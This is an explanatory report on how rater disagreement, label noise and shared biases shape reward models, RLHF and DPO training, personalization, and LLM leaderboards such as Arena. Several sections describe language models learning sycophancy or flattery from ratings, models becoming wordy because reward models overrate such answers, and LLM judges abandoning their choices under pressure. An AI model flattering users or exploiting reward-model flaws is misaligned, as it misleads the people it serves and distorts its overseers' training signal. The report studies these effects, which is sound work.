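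Hiding a model's name works only if people can't recognize the model from its answers. The developer of the blind-voting website told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which" (VentureBeat). GPT-4o used many emoji, and GPT-5 often ended by offering to do something more. Surge AI left these habits in, so evaluators who used ChatGPT every day probably could often tell the two apart.

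Surge AI's result could have come from a small share of evaluators recognizing GPT-4o and favoring it out of loyalty. GPT-4o won about 53% of the votes, leaving out ties. It could have done so against an equally good model if evaluators who recognized it cast 15% of the votes and gave it 68% of those, while the remaining votes split evenly. Recognition could also have hurt GPT-4o if some evaluators had read about its flattery and marked it down.

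Removing the formatting makes the models harder to recognize, but it also removes some of the features people disagreed about. Surge AI's evaluators praised GPT-4o's emoji and natural phrasing. A user who likes those might prefer GPT-4o in ChatGPT and GPT-5 on the website, even if reputation influenced neither choice. This could explain why one test leaned slightly toward GPT-5 and the other toward GPT-4o, although both leads were small enough to be due to chance.

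Researchers can leave the style of the answers unchanged and measure recognition by asking people, after each vote, to guess which model wrote which answer. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked. Counting how often people attribute the answer they preferred to their favorite model would be misleading, since fans may assume that any good answer came from their favorite.

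Another method is to show two answers from the same model and randomly label one "GPT-4o" and the other "GPT-5". Style then can't help readers match the answers to the names, so any consistent preference must come from the names themselves. Paul could try this with a friend's help. If B wrote both answers and he keeps choosing the one labeled B, the label is influencing his choice.

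## What disagreement does to preference data and reward models

A developer might pay Ines, Paul and several thousand other people to compare answers, then train a new model on their votes. Two groups can produce the same vote counts, and so the same model, even if that model suits nearly everyone in one group and fails a large minority in the other.

### From a vote to a trained model

Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next token, and add one that outputs a single score, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). For each vote, the training program computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the scores fit the vote less well:

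loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the two answers. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. If a share q of the votes on a pair favors one answer, the average loss on that pair is lowest when that answer leads by ln(q / (1 − q)). For example, a 58% share gives a lead of 0.32 logits.

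The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly without moving too far from where it started. The usual target is

average score − τ × distance from the starting model

The distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and τ sets how much that change counts. If the starting model wrote two answers equally often, the ideal trained model writes the higher-scoring one with odds of exp(gap / τ) to 1. For a score gap of 0.32, that is 58% of the time if τ is 1 but 96% if τ is 0.1, so a narrow majority of votes can decide almost every answer.

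Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so disagreement affects it in much the same way.

### Labels that flip by chance

Suppose a share p of voters really prefers answer A, and a share e of all labels flips at random because people misread, misclick or waver. The share of recorded votes for A is then

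p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

The table applies this to a true preference of 70%.

| Labels flipped | Recorded preference | Score gap in logits | Votes needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 6 times |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 25 times |

A rate of 20% is realistic, since people who judged the same answers again after three days seemed to go against their usual preference about one time in five. The last column is 1 / (1 − 2e)² because the lead over 50% shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, and the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead.

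As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the answer most people prefer still gets most of the votes. Given enough votes, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores. Smaller gaps have much the same effect as a larger τ, so a developer can partly compensate by lowering τ.

Experiments fit this fairly well. Wu, who ran the study of swapped choices, also flipped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and trained two sizes of reward model on the altered data. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy at predicting votes by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss much of the weakening of the score gap. For narrow preferences, the formula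 predicts that the gap halves at 25%, between the two results.

With half the labels flipped, the data contain no information about preferences, but the reward model still produced confident scores. These scores partly tracked length, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained on half-flipped labels did no better than a random pick, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

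*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with random ones, and its reward model still scored 75.7% on a standard test, compared with 84.3% with no noise. This doesn't contradict the point above, because a random label in a simple two-way vote is right about half the time, so "50%" noise here is the same as flipping a quarter of the labels. When the researchers made every label random, accuracy fell to 53.2%.

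The reassuring result about order depends on labels flipping equally often in every comparison. Suppose A really beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If 10% of labels flip in the first comparison and 40% in the second, perhaps because B's answers are long and technical, the recorded figures are 58% and 54%. A now looks stronger than B, and collecting more votes with the same flip rates won't correct that. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO's performance fell quickly as this kind of uneven flipping increased, while a version that estimated each label's chance of being wrong deteriorated much less. The flips were artificial, however, and real errors may be harder to predict.

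Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. The result probably overstates the danger from hesitant voters. Someone who can't decide between two answers will pick the better one about half the time, whereas the experiment made all those votes wrong.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, which by the formula would mean needing about 20 times as many votes. But some of those labels may be right by a different standard, because the dataset combines two sets of instructions. Some voters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one.

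### Two populations with the same votes

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes but tastes differ. When offered a concise and a detailed answer, 60% of users choose the concise one nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose it one time in ten. The concise answer's share of the pooled votes is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%

so the reward model puts it ahead by 0.32 logits. A population in which every person chooses the concise answer 58% of the time would produce the same votes and the same scores. So would one in which everyone has a 70% preference for it and 30% of labels flip.

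If each prompt has one label from an unidentified person, these populations are indistinguishable no matter how much data is collected, because each label has a 58% chance of favoring the concise answer in either one. Collecting several votes from each person would help, because one person's votes on two similar pairs of answers match 82% of the time in the divided population and 51% of the time if everyone has the same mild preference.

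Training on the pooled score affects users very differently in the two cases. With τ at 0.1, the new model writes the concise answer 96% of the time. People with a mild preference lose almost nothing, but in the divided population, 40% of users now nearly always get an answer they would reject nine times in ten. A service that gave each group its usual choice would match 90% of votes instead of 58%.

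The prompt sometimes reveals what a user wants. If the minority of users who like detail also ask longer questions, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled votes can learn to favor detailed answers to long questions. Those users then get some of what they want, even if no one recorded who voted. But if two users type the same prompt, and one wants a concise answer while the other wants a detailed one, the reward model has to give the concise answer the same score for both.

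### What pooled votes rank first

With three or more answers, pooled training can rank an answer first even though most people prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the voter was. They proved that with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others.

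Suppose 60% of users rank a concise answer first, a standard one second and a detailed one last. The other 40% rank standard first, detailed second and concise last. Everyone votes according to their ranking.

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes against concise | | 40% | 40% |
| Votes against standard | 60% | | 0% |
| Votes against detailed | 60% | 100% | |
| Average (Borda count) | 60% | 70% | 20% |

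The concise answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but the reward model gives the standard one the highest score. If the developer had left out the detailed answer, which nobody ranks first, the concise one would have scored highest.

That may be a good compromise, since 40% of users rank the concise answer last, but it depends on how much each group cares, and comparisons reveal little about that. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including the information makes the answer 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the rest. Average usefulness would rise by 3.2 points, but 80% of users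 would vote against including it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average usefulness from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited votes. The comparisons do give the correct order if every answer's value varies between voters in the same random way. Chance variation often meets this condition, but differences in taste usually don't, because some answers divide people far more than others.

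The ranking also depends on which answers the developer collects. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. Those two were almost tied, with a vote of about 49.8% to 50.2%, so a small change could reverse them. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equal group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks medium first, although long and short have higher average value. But medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so with τ at 0.1 the trained model would favor it only slightly, writing about 36% medium summaries, 32% long and 32% short.

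Borda count limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out could be dangerous to follow. But it can reward dishonest voting. In the table's example, the 60% could make the concise answer win by falsely voting for detailed over standard, which would cut standard's average to 40%. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in the result might.

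The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited votes, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of answers, which change as training proceeds. Borda count is therefore best taken as an approximate description of what pooled training favors.

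### Biases that voters share

A bias that most voters share can reverse a preference, whereas random flips can only pull it toward 50%. Suppose answer B is worse than A by 0.2 logits but flatters the user, and flattery is worth 0.5 logits to the average voter. B then leads by 0.3 logits and wins 57% of the votes. A larger dataset only makes the estimate of that 57% more precise. Asking five people about each pair and keeping the majority vote makes the problem worse by raising B's share to 64%. With τ at 0.1, the trained model chooses B over A 95% of the time.

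*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how bias in comparisons passes to the reward model and then to the trained model. Roughly, training increases agreement with the user if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to score higher than its other answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in raters' state can affect the reward model in the same way.

Human votes may contribute less to flattery than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that parts of human preference datasets favor answers that validate the user, but often where agreement is appropriate, as it might be when someone describes a reasonable decision. The problem was clearer with LLM judges. When a judge's instructions described kindness in terms of validation and deference, training made the model agree too readily. The researchers didn't train models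 on the human votes, so those votes could still have a similar effect.

Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't remove the risk of bias either. In Wu's tests of 15 models as judges, the typical model abandoned its own choice in 91% of cases when someone pressed it to. Ordinary labeling involves no such pressure, so this is better evidence that the judges' choices are fragile than that their labels are wrong. Software bugs can also introduce systematic errors. Wu cites one in the scoring of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

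Optimization can increase the effect of a small bias in the reward model, because the language model learns to write whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues describe models that became repetitive or far too wordy because such answers scored well. Those answers may have been rare in the original comparisons, so a reward model can predict held-out votes accurately and still overrate them.

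To reduce a shared bias, a developer has to change how people vote or what the model learns from the votes. Hiding model names, giving voters the facts they need and adjusting for length all help with particular biases. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace votes with automatic checks of the answer.

### Several labels for each pair

Collecting several labels per pair mainly reduces random error. If each person picks the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of five picks it 94% of the time. The same money would buy one label on each of five pairs, and a reward model that generalizes across similar pairs may improve as much from those labels.

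Extra labels also show which pairs divide people, if the developer records the full vote and not only the winner. The developer can then train a reward model to treat a 3–2 vote as 60% support for the winning answer. The model then gives the two answers similar scores, as it would if everyone found them nearly equal.

The developer therefore also needs to know which votes came from the same person. Many preference datasets have no lasting user IDs, so nobody can recover this from them. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second comparison from each annotator can help, because they can use it to estimate how much people differ on a pair and correct DPO's objective. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) recommend asking people to rank three or more answers instead. They proved that such rankings can reveal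 the full range of tastes, whereas a limited number of two-way votes per person can't in general, however many people vote. A developer might therefore learn more by asking Paul to rank three lesson plans than by showing him another pair.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can also output two numbers for each answer: its average value to users, m, and how much that value varies, s. The chance that A beats B is then

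P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A detailed answer that some people love and others hate should get a large s.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea by training a reward model on HH-RLHF without labels showing whether each voter was choosing for helpfulness or harmlessness. By the model's estimate, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in value when it was trained on helpfulness votes alone, 23% on harmlessness votes alone, and 47% on both. The higher share with both sets of votes showed that the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

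They then used the spread to score answers more cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of vote preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A related version, which predicted a full distribution of values, did so 13% of the time when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

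Votes alone can't determine both m and s, though, because multiplying every m and s by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. An answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2.

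The results are promising but mixed. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on datasets with several judgments per pair, then tested them on RewardBench and PPE-P. RewardBench checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, and PPE-P compares the model's choices with human preferences.

| Training data and test | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Spread without the two bars | Spread with the two bars |
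|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4 to 82.1% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | up to 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9 to 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4 to 63.0% |

Predicting a spread made little difference until the researchers added the two bars. But the labels for the bars came from another reward model or from LLM judges, so the new reward models also had a second source of information about quality. That could explain much of the improvement on RewardBench, especially since agreement with human preferences hardly rose. A fairer test would give the same extra labels to an ordinary reward model.

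The developer also can't tell from a spread which users like an answer. Cautious scoring favors answers that few people hate, which makes sense when an answer could cause harm. But if users disagree only about length, it would push both Ines and Paul toward a medium-length answer that neither wants.

### Keeping several acceptable answers

Sometimes people who choose different answers would have accepted either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local life. For each prompt, three people marked each of three AI-written answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would have discarded the others.

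One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A voter who has to pick one date appears to reject the other, even if they find both reasonable.

The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. If all three people had to accept an answer for it to count, random acceptance would give two or more such answers on 18% of prompts, and the study found 21.5%. These figures mainly reflect how willing people were to accept an answer. Chua and colleagues also collected written reasons, which are better evidence that some of the discarded answers had a sensible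 basis. For example, on a question about speaking Malay in a private company, the most accepted answer gave practical advice, but a majority also accepted one that explained the tension with national identity.

The finding still matters for how developers collect votes. A forced choice always produces a winner, so it can't show that a voter would have been happy with both answers. If developers gave all acceptable answers the same reward, training would not favor any of them, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep them in roughly their original proportions. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so the effect on users is unknown.

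### Reward models fitted to the user

If the voters' identities are known, the reward model can take the user into account. Poddar, Wan and colleagues developed an early version in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Their model infers a hidden description of each user and uses it to score answers.

In the divided population, someone who chooses a concise answer once has a (0.6 × 0.9) / 0.58 ≈ 93% chance of belonging to the group that usually does. A reward model given one earlier vote from a person could predict that person's next vote correctly 82% of the time, compared with 58% without it. Real people are rarely so sharply divided, so the gain is usually much smaller.

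Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared pooled and separate reward models using 60 simulated raters who favored concise, detailed or technical answers. One model trained on all the raters' votes predicted 47% of votes correctly, while separate models for three automatically detected groups predicted 68%. Pooling conflicting votes doesn't by itself explain why the pooled model did worse than a coin toss, so some of the improvement must have a cause other than separating the groups.

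### PRISM-X

The best test with real people is *PRISM-X* (2026), by Kirk, Liu and colleagues. They invited back participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, two years after the ratings were collected. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, each compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The third was trained on the same pooled data, plus a short code for each user learned from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the user in its instructions, and for some participants it was a larger Llama model.

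Participants typed an opening prompt, chose the best of four models' replies, and then talked to all four for at least two minutes before rating them out of 100. They did this four times, on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the ordinary model |
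|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the user's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | | |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adding each user's own ratings contributed another 1.5 points, a statistically significant gain, but the difference wasn't significant when people ranked the models. After the first reply, the personalized model would have won about 53% of direct choices against the pooled one. One user would need more than 2,000 comparisons to confirm a lead that small.

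Length explains part of the advantage over the ordinary model. First replies from the two newly trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary one. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a 49-character difference would multiply them by about 1.25. The odds were actually 1.46 times the ordinary model's for the personalized model and 1.31 times for the pooled one, so length could account for most of the pooled model's lead on first replies. The personalized model kept a significant advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

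The description of the user did worst, even though steering by instruction had done best in Fradkin and colleagues' simulation. Replies generated with the description were the shortest, at 262 characters, and adjusting for length removed most of the disadvantage. The descriptions included age, gender and employment, which may reveal little about how someone wants answers to be written. Larger commercial models would probably make better use of them.

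Personal training may have added so little for several reasons. PRISM's answers were short, so they revealed little about people's tastes for tables or long explanations. The pooled model could also learn what people who ask certain kinds of questions tend to like. People's judgments were also inconsistent. When Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ratings of four conversations with their ranking of the same four, the same model came first in both only 69% of the time. The small gain is therefore better evidence about this dataset than about how much personalization could achieve with a year of someone's choices.

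### Simulated users in place of real ones

Researchers often test personalization on simulated users because recruiting people is expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant from that person's profile. Across all participants, the simulated and human rankings of the four models had correlations of 0.98 or more.

The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favorite model 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. It also reversed the order of the personalized and pooled models when reading the human conversations. A simulated user like this can detect a large difference between training methods, but it is a poor test of whether a model suits one person better than another.

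Simulated users also behaved differently from people. In their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one only 7%, though the order was random. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users flattered the models, wrote polished messages and preferred general policy debates to subjects such as abortion or immigration. Newer simulators may do better, but this one would have misled developers about how people talk to their models.

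### Whether personalization rewards flattery

A model trained only on Paul's votes may learn to tell him what he wants to hear, or to write fluent lesson plans with wrong dates. It would lack the votes that a pooled dataset would include from people who noticed the mistakes and voted against those answers. The model could then repeat Paul's errors and make him more confident in them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that personalized models could create an echo chamber around each user.

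*From Preference Data to Personalization* found that giving models a matching user profile, or earlier conversation that revealed the user's views, made them agree more often when they shouldn't. The users were synthetic and the questions came from a benchmark, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o suggests that pooled training also rewards flattery, so returning to pooled votes would not remove the incentive. In PRISM-X, training on ratings raised sycophancy, as scored by an AI judge, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, averaged over the pooled and personalized models. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.2 points higher, so flattery may account for roughly one point of the improvement in ratings, and more specific answers may account for about two.

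Personalization could still make flattery worse over time. In PRISM-X's human conversations, more sycophantic replies tended to precede more sycophantic user messages, and vice versa. With simulated users, however, the models became less sycophantic when the users became more so. A developer who tested only on simulated users might therefore underestimate the problem.

A more practical reply is to personalize only some of the score:

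score = shared score for accuracy and safety + personal score for style

Everyone's votes, or preferably expert checks, would determine the shared part, while Paul's choices would affect only length, layout and tone. He would get the worked reasoning he likes without the wrong dates. This should work well for tables or emoji, but it is harder where style affects substance, since a gentle tone can soften a necessary correction. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers have no clear line between sycophancy and personalization.

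Developers can also ask people what they want instead of inferring it from what pleases them. PRISM-X participants gave methods based on stated preferences or explicit ratings an average of 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or personality. Paul could then ask the model to give long explanations and to correct him, even if he later rates the corrections low. To find out whether that protects him, researchers would have to follow users for months and record their uncorrected mistakes as well as their ratings.

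## Ranking models when voters disagree

A leaderboard has the same problem as a reward model trained on pooled votes, because it gives each model one score regardless of who is asking. If groups of voters want different things, it may be impossible to rank the models in a way that fits the votes.

Suppose three groups use models A, B and C, and everyone in a group ranks them the same way.

| Group | Share of users | First | Second | Third |
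|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 40% | A | B | C |
| Teachers | 35% | B | C | A |
| Translators | 25% | C | A | B |

Programmers and translators prefer A to B, so A beats B with 65% of the votes. B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Whichever model is ranked first, a majority prefers another. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out that no single ranking can then agree with every pairwise result.

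Bradley-Terry produces a ranking anyway. If each pair gets the same number of votes, B comes first, because its average win rate (55%) is higher than A's (52.5%) or C's (42.5%). The fitted scores predict that B will win about 52% of its comparisons with A, but it actually wins 35%.

### How often cycles occur

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in Arena's votes on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

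Some cycles are probably due to chance. If three models are equally good, the winners of their three pairings will form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) had eight models play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and found no cycles in the full set of 31,472 games, but an average of two in each random sample of 1,000 games.

A cycle does the most harm when it involves the best models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting rules to 33,000 early Arena conversations. The resulting rankings were close to the Elo ratings, and there was a cycle among three weak models. In every dataset that Gharat and colleagues tested, one model beat each of the others. In the image votes, that model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. So there is usually a single winner, even if the order below it is partly arbitrary.

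A single buyer can also face a cycle when comparing models on several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and length as voters and found cycles in 51 of 57 exam subjects. But it searched many combinations of measures and models in each subject, so finding at least one cycle is less surprising than it sounds.

### Splitting the votes by language

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* makes the strongest case against a single ranking. It analyzes about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages, and reports that nearly two thirds of those votes cancel out, though its introduction gives the share as 72%.

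A vote cancels when someone else made the opposite choice between the same two models. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 of the votes for A, so 80% of the votes cancel. When a win is narrow, a large share of votes always cancels, whether the voters belong to opposed groups or all have the same mild preference. With the study's average of 67 votes per pair of models and its spread of scores, roughly three quarters of votes would cancel even if no voter was more likely than another to choose a given model, so the cancelling is not evidence of opposed groups.

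The paper also calls the top 50 models "statistically indistinguishable" because none of them should beat another more than 53% of the time. That figure is based on the 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website in May 2026, and on the paper's own conversion, in which 400 points equal one logit. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds, the win rate is 57%, which about 400 decisive votes can distinguish from 50%. In the study's own data, the first model leads the fiftieth by 268 points, or an 82% win rate on the usual scale. That scale also fits the paper's other results better. The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in about a tenth of votes, but under the paper's conversion even the best model would have only a 67% chance against the worst.

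The researchers then fitted separate rankings to 388 groups of votes, divided by language, language family, type of task, or a combination. Some models' ranks changed a lot. Grok 4, for example, was third or fourth overall but last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. When the votes were split by language, the gap between the best and worst model grew roughly a hundredfold. The researchers take this as a sign that people who share a language agree with each other much more.

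Small samples are a likelier cause of most of that growth. The global gap is 277 points, and a gap a hundred times larger would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one, which no real difference in quality could produce. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model, so many models probably got extreme scores, as in the personal Bradley-Terry rankings. Rankings fitted to random groups had smaller gaps, but this supports the paper's view only if those groups were equally small. Some rankings were based on very little data. In the paper's Italian creative writing example, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat an Amazon Nova model, and the formula ranked all four even though nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

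### Choosing a small set

The paper proposes replacing the single leaderboard with a small set of rankings that together cover as many votes as possible. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the model the voter preferred at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. The simplest method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until it reaches a target such as 95%. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. At the 65% threshold, the five came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge.

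Coverage counts a vote as explained if any ranking in the set predicts it correctly, so five random rankings would do about as well. If each puts the models in a random order and predicts every winner with near certainty, it covers half the votes. All five miss a given vote only once in 32 times, so together they cover about 97%. One ranking and its exact reverse would cover nearly every vote. But a user choosing a model has to know beforehand which ranking to trust, and an English-speaking programmer has no reason to consult the ranking for Thai, even if it happens to predict their vote.

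To choose a set of models, the researchers first estimate which rankings each voter might agree with, giving more weight to those that predicted the vote well. They then use these rankings to calculate the chance that each of the other models would have been at least as good as the winner. A model covers the vote if that chance is at least 80%. One set of six models covered 39% of votes, while the top six in the global ranking covered 21%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro heads both lists, yet covers 16% of votes on its own in one and 11% in the other. Coverage therefore seems to have been measured differently for the two lists, which could account for part of the improvement. A fairer test would fit each language's ranking to some of its votes and check whether that ranking predicts the rest better than the global ranking does.

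### Leaving room for large minorities

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, keep a single ranking but change how a model earns a place near the top. Their condition, called local stability, applies to the top k models for every k:

share of users who prefer an outside model to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

No outside model may be preferred to all of the top three, for example, by more than a third of users.

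In one example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry ranks them in alphabetical order, so the top three are a, b and c, but 40% of users prefer f to all three. Since 40% is more than a third, the ranking fails the test. Replacing c with f would put every user's favorite in the top three.

Pairwise totals can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with identical totals, in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c and the alphabetical ranking serves people well. As with preference data, distinguishing the two populations requires several answers from the same person. Their algorithm finds a few models that suit many users, sets those users aside, and looks for models that suit the rest. The number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to k. In one simulated run,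 the typical user answered 24 questions and the busiest answered 95. A simpler version typically needed five questions per user, still more than the 2.5 or so votes each person cast in the 2023 Arena dataset.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for short lists. For a list of k models, it allows up to about 16/k of users to prefer a model outside the list when the algorithm picks a single set, and up to about 64/k when it builds a full ranking. For a top ten, both limits are over 100%, so the evidence for the method has to come from tests.

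Haghtalab and colleagues tested it on simulated users built from real Arena votes. They ranked 20 leading models within each of the 20 largest prompt categories and created users whose preferences clustered around those rankings. Bradley-Terry failed to meet the condition only for the top four and top five models, and it never failed when users within a category varied widely. The new rankings met the condition in every test.

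Even those failures may not have hurt anyone much. A March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in categories that made up 30% of the simulated population, but Bradley-Terry ranked it sixth and the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Since 30% exceeds both a quarter and a fifth, the neglected group probably consisted mostly of people who preferred an earlier version of the winning model. Local stability depends on how many users prefer an outside model, not on how much they prefer it, so this case is treated like the one in which 40% of users dislike a, b and c.

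### A mix of models

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. It chooses the probabilities so that a model drawn at random wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any fixed rival:

p₁ × P(1 beats j) + p₂ × P(2 beats j) + … ≥ 50% for every model j

where a model has a 50% chance against itself. For the programmers, teachers and translators, the answer is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. B, which Bradley-Terry ranked first, gets the smallest share. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%, even if every win is narrow.

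*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these probabilities can change abruptly. In its example, English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer 3 to 1. If 49% of users speak English, models 1 and 3 each get a probability of about 49.5%, but if 51% do, model 1 gets 100%.

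The robust version of the lottery protects groups by maximizing the worst result that any group, or any allowed mixture of groups, could get. In the six-model example, the ordinary lottery always picks model a, which is the favorite of 60% of users and the least favorite of the other 40%. If the robust version protects each group fully, it picks model a half the time and model f half the time, so every user gets their favorite half the time. This leaves the 60% worse off, since the ordinary lottery would always give them their favorite.

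On Arena votes grouped by prompt language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On the 20% of votes that Khalaf and colleagues had held back, the robust mix raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly for the best-served. This result is better evidence of real language differences than the wide gaps in the separate rankings, because differences due to chance would not carry over to new votes.

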